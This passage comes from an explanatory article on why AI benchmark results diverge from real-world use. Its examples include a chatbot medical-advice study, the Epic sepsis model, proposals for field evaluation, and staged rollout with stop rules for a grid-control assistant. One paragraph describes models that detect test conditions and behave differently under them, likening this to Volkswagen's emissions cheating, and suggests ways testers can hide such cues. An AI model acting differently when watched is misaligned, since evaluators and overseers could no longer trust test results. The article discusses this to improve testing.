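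Epoch's models worked alone, but a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, first released in 2025, tested how members of the public fared when using AI. The 1,298 participants read one of ten medical scenarios, then tried to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used one of three language models, and the others used any source they liked.

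| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. The models had the medical knowledge, but participants often left out important details or didn't act on a correct suggestion. The loss was much smaller in the dermatology experiment with the assistant CORA, where physicians with the AI were about 5 points less accurate than the AI alone. In this study, the public scored about 60 points lower than the models alone at identifying conditions. The physicians' training probably explains part of the difference, though the tasks also differed. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. That would have to be tested with people, since higher scores on medical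 exam questions wouldn't show it.

The best-known hospital case is the Epic sepsis model, which warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on patients from a different setting. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

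The developer had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model gave false alerts in about 16% of hospital stays. Mondal and Bhardwaj write that it incorrectly alerted on 18% of patients, but the 18% includes correct alerts. Nurses had to look into about eight alerts to find one case of sepsis, which is a heavy burden.

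Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 deployment cases (25 in another passage of their paper) and found the same gap between benchmark results and usefulness in education, health care, software and law. In one case, code-writing programs that scored well on the usual benchmark introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions. The cases show that the gap can occur in many fields, but they can't show how often, because few people write papers about systems that did well in tests and then worked as expected.

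### Why results change between the test and the workplace

A simulated control room may have the right power flows but leave out phone calls from angry customers, questions from colleagues and maintenance crews that finish late without telling anyone. Simulated people are even harder to get right. Bean and colleagues also had AI programs play the patients, and the results did not predict the failures they saw with real participants. A company can check the physical part of a simulator by replaying a recorded day, but it has to compare simulated operators with real ones on the same scenarios before relying on the simulated ones.

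The people in a test may also be unusual. Volunteers tend to like new technology, and managers tend to send their best staff. A small group can also differ from operators in general by chance. If the true rates at which operators catch wrong recommendations have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for eight operators has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. Giving each operator more wrong recommendations would measure that person's catch rate more precisely, but only testing more operators would reduce this margin.

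Sometimes the uncertainty comes from how results are judged. NIST's ARIA pilot showed how much the rule for settling doubtful cases can matter. If a lenient panel judges an assistant's advice in the test and a strict supervisor judges it in use, performance will seem to fall even though the assistant has not changed. Evaluators could detect this by having the same people judge a mixture of test cases and real ones without knowing which are which.

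Tuning a system to the indicator can also make evaluation results a poor predictor of results in use, and may be why the 118-bus grid controller scored lower on new scenarios. TNO points out that a model's training data may also have included the test questions. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

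Testing models on new material can show how much prior exposure matters. Epoch has models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that is almost ten years old, so the models know a lot about it. To see whether this knowledge explained their results, Epoch also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel is easier at that setting, but Astra also improved relative to top human players, who win about 85% of their runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. Mantell and Stewart conclude that knowledge of the old game can't be the only reason for the models' success. A grid company could do something similar by writing a few new scenarios just before each test and comparing the results with those from the old scenarios.

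A model can also behave differently when its inputs look like a test. In 2015, regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory conditions and ran the full emissions controls only then. An AI can develop similar behaviour through training, without anyone programming it on purpose. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. For a grid assistant, round numbers or an outage that always starts on the hour might reveal a test. Testers can build scenarios from live records, remove such clues, and check whether the assistant's behaviour changes.

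Finally, the system may change after evaluators test it. A supplier may update the model, the company may connect a new data source, or operators may find shortcuts. TNO wants consistent, repeatable tests so that an organisation can compare a new version with the old one. The comparison is possible only if the company knows about the update, so its contract should require the supplier to announce every change and keep the earlier version available.

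### Proposals for measuring AI in real use

Standard benchmarks mostly measure a system's immediate outputs. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call these first-order effects and want evaluators to study second-order effects too, which are the longer-term consequences of using the system. For example, a benchmark can measure how often an assistant summarises a document correctly, but not whether staff who use the summaries do better work a year later.

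They propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in several sessions over days or weeks. The organisers would assign people to systems at random and hide which system is which. They would record conversations, questionnaire answers and what people did next, and label what happened instead of only marking answers right or wrong. A system's prior exposure to test questions would be less of a problem, because nobody can predict what thousands of people will type. Red teams would look for failures, and field tests would then show how common those failures are in ordinary use.

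*Reality Check* is a position paper and doesn't report a trial of its own. It acknowledges that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal effects on democracy or the economy. In 2025, it found no infrastructure or community for this kind of evaluation.

FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, is an attempt to build one. Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, two of the researchers behind *Reality Check*, describe it in the white paper *Real-World AI Evaluation*. Panels of people would work through realistic tasks online while software records whether they use the AI, ignore it, overrule it or go back to their old way of working. Scripted chatbot sessions would run through the same tasks. Human-designed scoring rules and an AI judge would classify the results so that evaluators could separate different causes of a gap.

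In an invented example, human raters find that 90% of the scripted sessions succeed, but only 60% of the panel's sessions do. The 30-point difference comes from how people use the system. If the AI judge rates 75% of the panel's sessions as successful, it overestimates their success rate by 15 points, and a company that relied on it would see only half of that difference.

FRAME plans six groups of indicators: how much people use a system, how they fit it into their tasks, how well it works for different groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and longer-term effects on society. One of the more useful examples of an indicator is rework, the time people spend checking and correcting a system's output. If an assistant saves a dispatcher four minutes per plan but the dispatcher spends five minutes on rework, the dispatcher loses a minute per plan, even if every final plan is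 right. The white paper gives an example from transport, in which panels and automated runs help to show which steps in routing or notifying customers still need a dispatcher.

FRAME has so far published a design but no trial results. The white paper leaves out precise formulas for the indicators until members have validated them. It describes several kinds of validity as "strengthened" compared with model-centred testing, but these are predictions. FRAME's trials also differ from real use. Participants know they are in a study, and their tasks are stand-ins for real work, partly to protect people and confidential data. Recruiting specialists such as nurses helps, but a nurse at home with an invented patient works under different conditions from a nurse on a ward. The obvious way to test the approach is to compare its indicators with what later happens at the organisations that sponsor its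 trials.

Mondal and Bhardwaj focus on people's abilities. They define the usefulness of a system as a change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a list of indicators for one kind of user with one goal in one setting. The result depends on which baseline evaluators choose. Suppose operators solve 7 of 10 difficult scenarios before the assistant arrives. Six months later, they solve 9 with it and 6 without it. The assistant adds 3 compared with working unaided on the same day, but 2 compared with the original baseline, and the operators' own ability has fallen by 1. All three numbers are correct, but a company that reports only the first will not expect operators to do worse than they originally did when the assistant is unavailable.

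This approach could detect a loss of skill, but someone has to bring operators back after six months. It also keeps results for different groups of users separate, because an average could hide that experienced staff benefit while new recruits get worse. Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their framework with an invented company that is deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. They don't report using it in a real company.

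*Real-World AI Evaluation* calls standing panels and close observation resource-intensive, and proposes that organisations share the infrastructure instead of each building their own. Partners would join through paid tiers, for which it gives no prices. Under the proposal, sponsors could ask questions and fund studies but would not control the methods, analysis or publication. Twenty operators who each attend four half-day sessions give up 40 working days in a profession that is often short of staff, and analysing the recordings takes further time.

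### The case for standardised tests

A standardised test can run overnight, and any team with the same software can repeat it. Versions are simple to compare because they all face the same tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These times come from simulations and might differ in an office. Two hospitals that try two assistants can't compare them as cleanly, because their patients and staff differ.

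Field evidence also comes late. Epoch had published its results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by 23 October, and newer versions of both were out by mid-November. A six-month study of operators' skills could easily end after the supplier has withdrawn the model. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many people see this kind of work as slower and more expensive than benchmarking, and they also credit benchmarks with driving major improvements in AI.

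These are strong arguments for running standardised tests first, but weaker arguments for running only those tests, because they may not measure how well a system works in use. In the chatbot study, testing the models alone was quicker and more precise, but the result was off by about 60 points as a prediction of what the public would achieve.

Bad test results are also more informative than good ones. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in a simulator with clean data and no time pressure, there is little reason to expect better advice during a storm, and the company can reject the assistant without a field trial. A good result only justifies moving on to a more realistic test. However, a simulator can be unfairly hard or contain errors, so someone should look at the failures before rejecting a system.

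Field results about people stay valid longer than results about the model. A new model may barely change how often operators check a sensor page at night or how they respond to a fluent explanation. A company can apply such findings to a new version and repeat only the parts of the study that the update could affect. It still has to check occasionally that people behave the same way, especially after a change to the display.

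### Staged deployment and stop rules

A company can use both tests before launch and evidence after it by introducing the system in stages. It can use each stage to check predictions based on the previous one, and decide in advance which results will make it stop. Here is how the grid company might do this with an improved version of assistant A.

| Stage | What happens | What the company learns | Example of a stop rule |
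|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The assistant receives live data, but operators don't see its advice | Whether its accuracy holds on real data | Accuracy is more than 3 points below the test result |
| Supervised use | Two operators use it on day shifts, and a colleague checks every action | Whether advice arrives in time and operators catch mistakes | An operator accepts advice to energise a line under repair |
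| Limited use | One region uses it on all shifts, with random audits | How many mistakes get through, and whether nights are worse | Auditors find 9 or more missed mistakes in 400 recommendations |
| Full use | The whole network uses it, and audits continue | Whether staff keep their skills and updates cause problems | The same rules, applied to each region |

The audits are essential because people don't report mistakes they haven't noticed. *Real-World AI Evaluation* notes that incident logs and feedback buttons also lag behind events and can suffer from survivorship bias, because people who have given up on a tool no longer send feedback. Auditors should therefore choose recommendations at random and work out afterwards what the right advice would have been.

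Suppose the tests predicted 50 wrong recommendations per thousand, of which operators would miss 20%, or 10. In the first region, auditors find that operators miss 28 per thousand. If the assistant now makes 70 mistakes per thousand and operators miss 40% of them, both parts of the prediction were wrong. Bringing only the assistant's error rate down to the predicted level would reduce the 28 to 20, while bringing only the operators' miss rate down to the predicted level would reduce it to 14. The company should therefore start with the display and the night shift, and also look for the live data that the assistant handles badly.

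The company also needs to choose the audit size and limit in its stop rule carefully. Under a rule that stops the system when auditors find 9 or more missed mistakes in 400 recommendations, a system with the predicted rate of 10 per thousand would be stopped only about 2% of the time, which is the rule's false-alarm rate. A system with a rate of 28 per thousand would be stopped about 79% of the time. An audit of 200 recommendations with a limit of 6 would have a similar false-alarm rate but would stop the worse system only about half the time. At 50 recommendations a day, the larger audit covers eight days of advice. Checking the running total every day would cause more false alarms, so the company should fix the dates of the checks as well as the limit.

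The company can rely on counts for frequent mistakes, but it can't wait for several deaths before acting, and even after a year without a failure, the rate of rare failures could still be considerable. For such harms, the rule has to be based on an earlier warning, such as advice that an interlock had to block.

A staged rollout can also improve the comparison. If the company draws lots to decide which regions get the assistant first, the remaining regions show what would have happened without it over the same weeks. With only four or five regions, the comparison will still be rough.

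A stop rule needs someone with the authority to apply it and a fallback way of working. Managers who have announced a launch date will find reasons not to count the ninth mistake. The company should therefore give the decision to someone outside the project, define a missed mistake in writing before the first audit, and keep enough trained operators on shift to work without the assistant. Each surprise should then become a new test scenario. When the supplier updates the model, the new version has to pass all the scenarios, old and new, and then run silently again before operators see its advice.
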